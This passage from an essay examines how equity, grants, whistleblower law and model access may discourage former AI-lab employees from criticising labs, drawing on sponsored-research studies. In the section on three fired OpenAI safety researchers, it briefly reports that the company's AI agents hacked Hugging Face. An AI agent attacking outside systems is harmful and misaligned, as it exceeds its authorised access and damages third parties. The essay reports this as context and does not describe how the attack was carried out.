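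Ho criticised the valuation anyway, and readers can give him some credit for speaking against his own interest. His new company sells training data to the frontier labs, so he also risked annoying his customers. But his argument was mostly about whether the labs' revenue could keep up with their spending, so his case tells us little about whether a shareholder would reveal a safety problem.

A company can have more influence through its control over share sales. While OpenAI remains private, its former employees depend largely on the company to arrange a buyer. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock in one such sale. People who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could sell up to $10 million each. If holders offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees would have priority over former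 ones. Former employees could therefore receive the same price as current employees, as OpenAI had told Vox it expected, but be unable to sell as much.

In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. But Ho told Roytburg that he could not legally sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had ended.

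None of these reports describes OpenAI excluding a critic from a sale, but many former employees will remember that it threatened to do so in 2024. Someone who hopes to sell in the next tender offer has a reason to delay a critical essay until the money arrives. That might take only a few months, but a warning about a new model can lose most of its value by then.

A stock market listing takes away much of a company's control over whether former employees can sell their shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Once the restrictions on a former employee's shares end, that person can sell through any broker, and Anthropic cannot block the sale because the person has criticized it.

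In a lock-up, shareholders agree not to sell for a fixed period after a listing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, Anthropic's lock-up covers former as well as current employees and releases shares in stages, some on the first trading day and others only after the company reports its results for the second quarter of its 2027 financial year. The schedule applies to whole groups of shareholders, so it would be poorly suited to punishing one critic.

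Former employees remain exposed to the share price while they wait for their shares to be released. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to $88.30 by the close of trading on 20 November, a drop of about a fifth in a few days. A former employee who saw this might well want to avoid causing another fall before the next release date.

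Anthropic's employees also face limits on when they can sell their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that they could sell 10 percent on the day of the listing and another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. For later sales, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, many of them at least 60 days before the sale. The rule is meant to prevent trading on secret company information. It's unclear whether it applies to people who have left. If it does, they could not sell immediately after a bad headline, even one they had caused.

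### Jacob Coxon's two sets of shares

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had been ready to give up equity he had already earned because he would not sign a promise of silence.

His decision answers the common suspicion that AI researchers who issue warnings are making the technology sound powerful to raise the price of their shares. The interview appeared on 9 September, as Anthropic's listing approached, and Coxon had just given up what might have been a large gain. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably kept their stock.

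He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he might have profited from damaging its rival. But he attacked both companies when he resigned, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He believed that no company could safely build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and either would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares. If the shares influenced him at all, they should have made him milder about OpenAI. Axios did not report how many he owned.

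He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. His case shows that a former employee can criticise two of the largest labs forcefully in public in 2026, but it does not show what would happen to someone who disclosed confidential information.

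### What the whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws can override a contract that forbids a former employee from disclosing confidential information, but they generally protect only reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. The table compares three sets of rules in force with a proposed American law.

| Law | Former employees | Subject of the report | Who may receive it | Public criticism |
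|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not expressly covered | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Covered | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's reporting channel or public authorities | Protected only if it discloses a breach and meets further conditions |
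| US SEC Rule 21F-17 | Covered | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Covered | Breaches of federal law and serious dangers from AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company | Not protected |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which include the largest labs. The rules protect only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson, who wrote safety reports, might have qualified while he was at OpenAI, but Coxon, who worked on pre-training, probably would not have.

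The act protects a covered employee's report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company may not retaliate against the employee for the report or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

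It is unclear whether the act's whistleblower rules protect someone who has already left. An employee whom a lab fired for making a report could still sue, because the retaliation happened during the employment. A researcher who first contacts the attorney general a year after leaving would have to persuade a court that "employee" includes former employees. The rules do not protect essays or interviews.

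Since 2022, an older California law has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, whether publicly or to the authorities. Employers must also give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which a seven-day deadline like OpenAI's would just about meet. But the law covers only unlawful acts, so it doesn't help a former employee who thinks a lab is behaving recklessly but legally.

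The EU's rules are broader. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work, even after they have left the job, and it extends to the self-employed and to shareholders. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act, and the European Commission said this protection would apply from 2 August 2026. A former employee might, for example, report that a company had not assessed a serious risk from one of its most powerful models, which the act requires it to do.

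The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Normally, the person must first have reported the breach to an authority, either directly or after reporting it to the company, and received no appropriate response in time. They may go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach presents an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or have little chance of success.

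Retaliation under the directive includes dismissal, loss of income and the early cancellation of a contract. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the report caused the harm, and the company has to prove otherwise. This gives the whistleblower a big advantage when the main dispute is over the company's motive.

Most lab employees have a weaker claim to the directive's protection because of where they work. Member states put the directive into effect through their own laws, and the largest labs do most of their work in California. Someone who worked in a lab's Paris or Dublin office would have a much clearer claim than someone who had only worked in San Francisco, even if both knew about the same breach.

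Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede an individual from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects former employees and applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, $225,000 for separation agreements in which departing employees gave up their right to whistleblower awards.

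OpenAI's old agreements led to a similar accusation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate. The lawyer alleged that OpenAI had prohibited employees from telling the agency about securities violations and had made them waive any whistleblower award. The complaint also concerned the non-disparagement clauses, which Whistleblowers Blog said made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. On 1 August 2024 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the complaint, worried that the agreements might be "stifling" employees who wanted to make legally protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

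The SEC's whistleblower rule can apply to safety if a company has misled investors about it. If a lab told investors that a model had passed safety tests it had actually failed, a former employee could take the evidence to the SEC despite a confidentiality agreement. The employee could not rely on the rule to give the evidence to a newspaper, or to report a danger that the lab had described accurately to its investors.

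Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it, and it will lapse if it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. As introduced, the bill would protect whistleblowers who are current or former employees or contractors, and would prevent employers from using contracts to take away that protection.

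The bill addresses the main complaint in the Right to Warn letter. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. A researcher could take such a concern to a regulator or to Congress. But the bill would not protect a researcher who published the same concern on a blog, though the signatories wanted that protected too.

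### When a lab does not renew a critic's grant

In a hypothetical case, a researcher who assessed dangerous capabilities at a lab in San Francisco leaves, and the lab gives her a one-year grant for independent work. Nine months later she publishes an essay arguing that the lab's safety tests are too weak. She uses only public documents and breaks no promise. When the year ends, the lab declines to renew the grant, and a former colleague tells her privately that the essay was the reason.

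She would probably have no legal remedy. SB 53 does not help her because the lab no longer employs her and she made no report to the attorney general or anyone else on the act's list. California's law on separation agreements limits what an employer may put into a contract, but no contract prevented her from speaking. The SEC rule does not apply either, since she did not contact the agency and the lab did not stop her from doing so.

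She could not rely on the First Amendment right to free speech either, because it restrains only the government. A private company is generally free to choose which research it pays for. Unless the lab had agreed in the grant terms that renewal would not depend on her opinions, it would have met its obligations by paying for the full year.

If she had worked in Europe, the EU directive would give her the best chance of winning a retaliation claim, because it covers former workers and treats loss of income as a possible form of retaliation. But she criticised the quality of the tests and did not disclose a breach of the AI Act, so she has no protected disclosure and the court would not consider why the lab stopped the grant.

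Her legal position would be stronger if she had found evidence of a breach and reported it to the authorities before publishing. In Europe, she could then argue that the lab had cut off her income because of the report, and the lab would have to prove that it had another reason, such as a smaller budget. The lab might still dispute whether a discretionary grant is part of a work relationship.

In the United States, a report would help her less. If she had told the SEC that the lab misled investors, federal law would protect her from retaliation in her employment, but a grant from a former employer would be hard to describe as employment. If her information led to sanctions of more than $1 million, she could receive an award of 10 to 30 percent of the penalties. The award might exceed the lost grant, but such cases can take years and most tips do not lead to an award.

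The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law of 2002, made it a federal crime to deliberately harm a person's livelihood, whether or not they are an employee, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The lawyers who complained about OpenAI's agreements cited the act. Prosecutors would have to bring the case and prove the lab's intent beyond reasonable doubt, and even a conviction would not oblige the lab to fund the researcher again.

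The federal bill would not change the result for the essay, because she published it instead of taking her concern to an official. If she had gone to a regulator first, she could argue that the lab had punished a former employee for a protected report. She would still have to convince a court that declining to renew a grant counts as retaliation by an employer.

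## How continued funding and access can discourage criticism

### Terms a funding agreement can contain

A lab that sponsors a former employee will usually want a written funding agreement, and its terms can give the lab control over the work long before the funding is up for renewal. The most familiar term is pre-publication review. In its mildest form, this lets the sponsor comment on a draft. Stronger versions let the sponsor delay publication, remove passages or veto the whole paper. Even a right to comment gives the sponsor time to argue against a criticism in private or prepare a reply before the public sees it.

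An agreement can also give the sponsor ownership of the results, including data and software, so a researcher who loses the funding can't take the unfinished work to another funder. A clause allowing termination at will lets the sponsor end its support at any time without giving a reason. With both rights, a sponsor that dislikes where a study is heading can end it and take the data. This has much the same effect as vetoing the paper, even if the contract doesn't give the sponsor a veto.

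As far as Brundage reported, OpenAI's assurance to him covered only pre-publication review. Labs' agreements with the former employees they sponsor don't appear to be public, so it is hard to know how common the other terms are. Researchers have obtained such contracts in other industries, and a set from Coca-Cola gives a good idea of what a large company's lawyers ask for.

### Coca-Cola's research contracts

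Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Always read the small print*, compared Coca-Cola's public promises about research with its contracts. The company said that the scientists it funded had full control of their studies, that it had no right to prevent publication, and that its funding did not depend on the results. Ruskin's campaign group, U.S. Right to Know, sent 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries and received 87,013 pages, including five research agreements with universities in the United States and Canada.

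Several of these agreements let Coca-Cola read and comment on a paper before the researchers submitted it. The researchers could ignore the comments, but Coca-Cola could remove confidential information. In a contract covering work at the University of South Carolina, confidential information included the company's marketing and public relations plans. Coca-Cola could also delay publication by up to 120 days to file a patent or protect its commercial interests.

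The termination clauses were more worrying. Coca-Cola could end the South Carolina agreement on 15 days' written notice without giving a reason. Another contract funded a 2012 Louisiana State University study of what people drink while exercising in the heat. If Coca-Cola ended that study early, the researchers had to stop at once and hand over the company's data and all their unfinished work. They also needed the company's written approval to publish anything before the final report, although the same clause stated that Coca-Cola would not approve the content.

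Steele and colleagues argued that Coca-Cola could use these terms to stop an unfavourable study before there was a paper to publish, but they found no evidence that it had done so. They found one programme at South Carolina that the company seemed to have dropped. The researchers there had heard nothing from Coca-Cola for months, and nothing in the emails connected the decision to their results.

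In a reply printed in BMJ (2019), Coca-Cola repeated that it had no right to prevent publication and did not make funding conditional on the outcome. The contracts are compatible with these claims, but a company that can't block a finished paper may still be able to end the study before the paper is written.

Coca-Cola was willing to negotiate with at least some people. Its draft contract with the University of Toronto let the company approve or reject any communication that mentioned it or the grant. John Sievenpiper, a professor there, objected that this was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'", and after a long email exchange Coca-Cola settled for a requirement that both sides consult each other in good faith. Sievenpiper had a university post and an existing relationship with the company, which gave him much more bargaining power than someone who has just left a lab and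 is trying to pay a first employee.

Five contracts are a small sample. All of them predate the formal principles Coca-Cola published in 2016, and the universities could withhold or redact documents. U.S. Right to Know criticizes the food industry, and its largest donor is an organic consumers' association, but it put the contracts online for anyone to check. The terms were fairly ordinary. A compliance official at South Carolina told a colleague that Coca-Cola had a "substantial say" in how researchers conducted the work and handled the results, and that none of this was wrong or unusual. An AI lab could therefore gain similar powers over a former employee simply because its lawyers started from a standard research contract.

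### Renewal risk

Suppose a lab's agreement with a former employee contains none of these restrictions. The lab promises not to review anything, the researcher owns the results, and the money arrives every year for a fixed number of years. The researcher may still expect the lab to find a reason to stop paying, or to decline to renew, after a hostile essay. A simple model shows when this expectation is enough to keep someone quiet. The researcher stays silent if

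V < Δp × S

Here V is the most money the researcher would give up to publish the criticism, S is the support at stake, and Δp is how much the criticism raises the chance of losing that support. If the researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the lab will stop paying anyway and a 30 percent chance if they publish, Δp is 20 percentage points.

A nonprofit with a budget of $2 million a year might get half of it from a lab. If three years of the grant remain unpaid, $3 million is at stake. If criticizing the lab adds a 20 percent chance of losing all of that money, the expected loss from speaking is $600,000. The table varies this example. The figures are invented and undiscounted, so a dollar in three years counts as much as a dollar today.

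| Situation | Support at stake | Added chance of loss | Expected cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays half the budget, three years unpaid | $3 million | 20% | $600,000 |
| The same, but another funder would replace half the loss | $1.5 million | 20% | $300,000 |
| Lab pays 5% of the budget, three years unpaid | $300,000 | 20% | $60,000 |
| Lab has already paid everything irrevocably | $0 | 20% | $0 |

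The harm from losing a grant depends heavily on how much of the budget comes from the lab. A nonprofit that gets 5 percent of its money from a lab could carry on without the grant, but one that gets half would have to lay off staff, so the loss would probably feel worse than the $600,000 figure implies.

The last row assumes that the researcher doesn't want another grant. If they do, paying in advance removes less of the pressure than it seems to. When the first nonprofit has only one unpaid year left, its expected cost on the current grant has fallen to $200,000. But if its founder was otherwise certain of another three years at the same rate, the nonprofit could lose $4 million, and the expected cost is $800,000. The pressure may therefore be greatest near the end of a grant, when the researcher also knows the most.

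Δp is the researcher's own estimate. A lab's managers could sincerely tell a grantee to write whatever they like, and the grantee could still believe there was a 20 percent chance that those managers would change their minds or lose their jobs. Nobody seems to have measured what sponsored AI researchers believe about this. A lab that has never funded a harsh critic has no record of continuing to fund one, so it can offer its first grantee little more than a promise.

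V varies from one criticism to the next. Suppose our researcher would give up $1 million to publish evidence that the lab hid a failed safety test, $200,000 to publish an essay arguing that its tests are too weak, and $20,000 to point out that a chart in its latest report is misleading. If the lab pays half the budget, the researcher publishes only the evidence of the hidden test. If it pays 5 percent, they publish the essay too, but still don't mention the chart. A researcher could therefore truthfully say that they would speak out about anything really dangerous, while the lab escaped most of the ordinary criticism it would otherwise have received.

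Ordinary criticism of a lab benefits the public more than the person who writes it. If an essay leads a lab to test its models properly, everyone benefits, but only the author risks losing a grant. A researcher can therefore reasonably, and perhaps honestly, conclude that their staff's salaries matter more than one essay, even though the public would have been much better off with the essay.

Researchers also usually have easier options between publishing a criticism in full and staying silent, such as removing the lab's name or criticising "the industry" when the evidence concerns one company. Each change lowers Δp a little and may seem too small to count as self-censorship.

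### Harmless topics and agreeable researchers

The model begins with a researcher deciding whether to publish a criticism. Many sponsored researchers may never face that decision because of what they choose to study. Someone who expects trouble for investigating a lab's launch schedule can instead work on a general method for detecting deception in AI models. That work may be excellent and useful, but the researcher will not learn whether the lab rushed its launches and so will have no criticism of them to withhold.

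Coca-Cola's funding of research is a rough parallel. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, collected studies published between 2008 and 2016 that declared direct funding from the brand, and used a statistical method to sort them by topic. *The physical activity and nutrition-related corporate social responsibility initiatives*, a paper on food companies in Canada, cites their work as showing that Coca-Cola-funded publications emphasised physical activity over sugar in explaining weight gain. Exercise does affect weight, so all of those studies could be accurate, but a reader who relied on them would still think too little about soft drinks.

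Coca-Cola could have got the same result without any researchers changing their interests to suit the company, by funding scientists who already studied exercise. An AI lab can likewise choose which former employees to fund. It knows them well, often after years of working together, and can predict fairly accurately who will write a measured policy paper and who will call for the company to be shut down.

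A lab's grants can make public criticism milder even when every grantee can truthfully say they haven't censored themselves. Suppose ten people leave a lab, five inclined to criticize it harshly and five mildly, and the lab offers long grants to four of the mild ones. Those four can hire staff and keep publishing, while some of the harsh ones run out of savings and take other jobs. After a couple of years, most of what the public reads from this group is mild.

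Differences between sponsored and unsponsored researchers are therefore hard to interpret. If sponsored researchers criticize the lab more gently, they may fear losing the money, they may have picked safer subjects, or the lab may have picked gentler people. Brundage's mild farewell post is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI had known him for six years when it made its offer and could have guessed how he would write.

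### Gratitude

The model also leaves out gratitude. In Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment, the students who chose products for a client had no future support to protect, so S was zero and the model predicts that a seller's gift would make no difference.

The gift had a large effect for its size. It was worth two tokens, while choosers earned a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round. In the 2012 working paper, when gifts were impossible, choosers picked the product of the seller who could otherwise have given one 34.2 percent of the time. This rose to 67.9 percent after a gift and fell to 21.2 percent when the seller could have given one but kept the token. In the online appendix to Malmendier and Schmidt's published version, which covers about twice as many choices, giving raised the rate by 29 percentage points and withholding lowered it by 15.

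The choosers knew what was happening to them. At the end, the experimenters paid them for accurately estimating how often they had picked what the client wanted. Their average estimate was 64.0 percent, compared with a true figure of 63.9 percent. They thought other choosers had done so less often, 57.9 percent of the time. In a questionnaire, 15 of the 24 choosers in that version of the experiment (62.5 percent) admitted that the gifts had influenced them, and 12 of those 15 reported warmer feelings towards the giver or a sense of obligation, though this is a very small sample.

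Asking sponsored researchers whether they feel biased might be more informative than one would expect if they are like these students. But the students answered anonymously and had nothing to defend. Researchers would damage their reputations by admitting that they felt obliged to a lab, and they might prefer not to think about whether they do.

In another version, the client could offer the chooser a share of the profits. When the client did, the gift had less influence, presumably because a bad choice now cost the chooser money. But only 30 percent of clients offered to share. When a client could have shared and didn't, choosers who had received a gift picked a much worse product almost 70 percent of the time, compared with almost 50 percent when sharing was impossible. They seem to have felt less loyal to a client who had been stingy with them. A researcher might similarly feel less loyal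 to the public if every independent funder had turned them down and only their old lab was willing to support them.

The experiment was designed to separate gratitude from fear, but a lab's grant can give a researcher reason to feel both. The lab can read everything the researcher publishes before deciding on next year's funding. The researcher could therefore hold back partly to protect the grant and partly because criticising a generous former employer feels rude, and may not know which reason was stronger.

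### Access to models

A researcher who loses a grant can look for another donor, but only OpenAI can provide early access to its unreleased models. The same is true of a lab's training records, internal monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers. In the model, other funders reduce S because they can replace part of the lost money, but they don't help a researcher whose work depends on access to one particular company.

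A lab could pay a researcher three years of salary today, but it can't give them access to a model it has not yet trained. Nearly all the access that a researcher cares about is in the future, so the lab can still withhold it. A binding contract could help, but the researcher would have to enforce it, and the lab could always answer questions slowly and send less interesting documents.

METR depends on the labs in this way even though it doesn't take their money for its evaluations. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, but not details of how it designs its models. An evaluator with such access can find out far more than an outsider, but also has far more to lose if the company doesn't renew it.

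Withdrawing access also hurts the lab, which gains credibility from letting outsiders in. This protects a well-known evaluator more than an individual former employee, whom the lab could simply leave off the list of testers for its next model.

### The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents hacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had allowed outside investigators from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records, and Korbak had been their main technical contact. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

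OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the firing. Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reported.

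Balesni and Korbak both feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. METR had just embarrassed the company by helping to reveal how large the Hugging Face attack was, so ending the relationship would have been a clear case of a lab using access to punish criticism.

OpenAI denied the researchers' allegations. It said that each of them had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the violations were not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that it did not fire people for raising concerns and was still committed to working with outside evaluators. Hindustan Times reported that the company had suspected the three of leaking its model designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the firings, its security staff had examined their phones and found that some of them had set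 their Signal messages to disappear, which could be a way to hide leaks or simply a preference for privacy. The public statements do not establish which side is right.

METR declined to comment on the firings when NPR asked. Outsiders can't tell whether it was being cautious because it needed OpenAI's cooperation or was simply reluctant to discuss another employer's staff.

The feared break had not happened by late November. After the firings, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

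This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI didn't want to drop METR. It is weaker evidence that Balesni was wrong to worry, because he and his colleagues had voiced that worry publicly. Dropping METR after that would have seemed to prove them right while politicians and journalists were paying close attention. A lone researcher with the same worry couldn't count on that much publicity.

The new access is also narrower than OpenAI had led people to expect. In September Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four agreements but argued that they fell short of that pledge. Under Apollo's terms, a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind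 a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms are better for the outsider than Coca-Cola's were in one important respect, because readers will know when something is missing. But four months is short, and Apollo will presumably want to come back. Its staff will know this while they write the reports.

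The firings may have had more effect on the people still working at OpenAI. Korbak had openly criticized the company before he was fired. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Understanding AI pointed out that a company that had fired critics in retaliation would have good reason to deny it, so OpenAI's denial can't do much to reassure anyone. The remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong, and the cautious ones may avoid anything that resembles it, including conversations with outside researchers that the company would have allowed.

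OpenAI's rules on handling secrets matter less to sponsored researchers, who are not employees and no longer learn new secrets. But they will have followed the dispute closely, often because they know the people involved, and it might well raise their own estimate of Δp. They may also worry about friends still at OpenAI. If Korbak is right that he lost his job over how he dealt with METR, publishing something awkward could get an outsider's helpful contact into trouble, and the outsider might leave it out for that reason alone.

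### Researchers who have already given something up

People who resign over safety have shown that they will make sacrifices for their beliefs, so a grant may seem unlikely to keep them quiet. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested. In the model, such people place a very high value on speaking. Someone who would give up $2 million for the freedom to criticise a lab is unlikely to hide a serious danger to avoid an expected loss of $600,000.

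I think this reply is right about serious dangers but much less convincing about the ordinary criticism that makes up most of a researcher's output. Kokotajlo gave up his equity to protect his right to say anything about OpenAI for the rest of his life. Nobody would give up that much to publish one essay on the weaknesses of a test. In the earlier example, even a researcher who valued the essay at $200,000 stayed silent.

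An idealist could also find it much harder to lose a grant than to give up shares. The shares are their own money, and someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may not care much about being rich. A grant pays for work that they think will make AI safer, and losing it means abandoning the project and dismissing colleagues who may have left good jobs to join it. They could also tell themselves, perhaps correctly, that keeping quiet about one bad decision at the lab would let them do more good over the next three years. The commitment that made them resign could therefore make them more cautious about criticizing the lab once it funds their work.

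Leaving a lab is not always a sacrifice or a protest. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Some had made clear that they were leaving over safety, but OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the eight for allegedly leaking information.

The people who have given up the most are probably the least likely to receive an offer from their old lab, or to accept one. Brundage, the only departing researcher known to have received such an offer, left OpenAI on good terms. We can infer little from his resignation about how much funding he would have risked to criticise the company.

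## What studies of sponsored research and silenced employees found

Most of the evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes what researchers say comes from medicine. Drug and tobacco companies have funded research for decades, and independent teams have compared the results with those of research funded by others. Economists have also studied analysts who rate companies they later join and employees whose contracts stop them from criticising their employer. None of these people are quite like a former AI safety employee on a lab's grant, so it matters in each study who paid and whom the researchers compared.

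### Company-funded trials of drugs and devices

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. The broadest evidence for it comes from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues used these papers to examine whether sponsored studies favoured the company's product more often, and whether weaker methods could explain the difference.

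| What they compared | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable finding on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusion that agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 means about 67 percent of the sponsored ones did. The difference is real but moderate, and many sponsored studies reached conclusions the company would not have liked.

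The row on harms is the most relevant to safety research but the least certain. It is based on four papers, and its interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report harms much more favourably than other studies, or somewhat less favourably.

The last row is the closest to self-censorship. Sponsored studies were more likely to have conclusions that did not match their own data. If 90 percent of other studies had conclusions that fitted their results, only about 75 percent of sponsored ones would. The tables in such a paper would be accurate, but the summary would give a more favorable picture than they support. This finding rests on only six papers, though, and its confidence interval comes close to 1.

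Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias in sponsored studies comes from something the standard quality checks miss. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how the studies assigned patients to treatments or kept track of them, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, analyses the data and words the conclusions. For example, a company can make its new drug look better by comparing it with a weak dose of an old one, even if the trial is otherwise sound.

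Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, which seems too strong. The review graded the evidence on efficacy results as moderate quality and on conclusions as low quality. Companies also choose which products to test and presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, so some of the difference could reflect good guesses about which drugs are effective. The comparison also covers only published results, and a sponsor that can end a study early, as Coca-Cola could under some of its contracts, may keep a bad result from being published.

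### Reviews of passive smoking

*Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995, all summarising the same body of evidence. It examined whether their conclusions depended on the quality of the article, the authors' affiliations or something else. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

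BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. This misreads the statistic, which is an odds ratio. The proportions were 94 percent for authors with ties and 13 percent for the others, so authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The odds were 29 to 2 and 10 to 65, a ratio of about 94, which falls to 88 after adjusting for article quality and a few other differences. Odds ratios become very large when nearly everyone in one group does something and hardly anyone in the other does. The estimate is also very imprecise, because only two of the 31 reviews by authors with ties reached a different conclusion.

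Even a sevenfold gap is far larger than the one in the drug trials. A reviewer has more freedom than someone running a trial, because they can choose which studies to trust and how much doubt to express. A former lab employee who writes essays about the lab has at least as much freedom as a reviewer.

Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so Barnes and Bero had to identify the ties in other ways. They may have missed some, in which case the true gap was probably larger. The study can't show why the authors with ties wrote what they did, since tobacco companies would have had reason to fund scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous.

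### Authors' opinions on disputed drugs

In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed about whether calcium-channel antagonists, a widely used group of drugs for high blood pressure and chest pain, were safe. In *Conflict-of-interest in the debate over calcium-channel antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) classified about 70 articles and letters from the debate as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked the authors about their financial relationships with drug companies. Ninety-six percent of supportive authors had a relationship with a company that made these drugs, compared with 60 percent of neutral authors and 37 percent of critical ones.

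More than a third of the critics had taken money from the makers of the drugs they criticised, so financial ties did not silence everyone. All of the supportive authors had a relationship with at least one drug company, whatever its products, compared with 67 percent of neutral authors and 43 percent of critics. This makes it harder to read the pattern as loyalty to one sponsor. Perhaps doctors who think well of drugs in general both defend them in print and accept consulting work from the companies. The sample was small, and the authors reported their own relationships, which some may have forgotten or left out.

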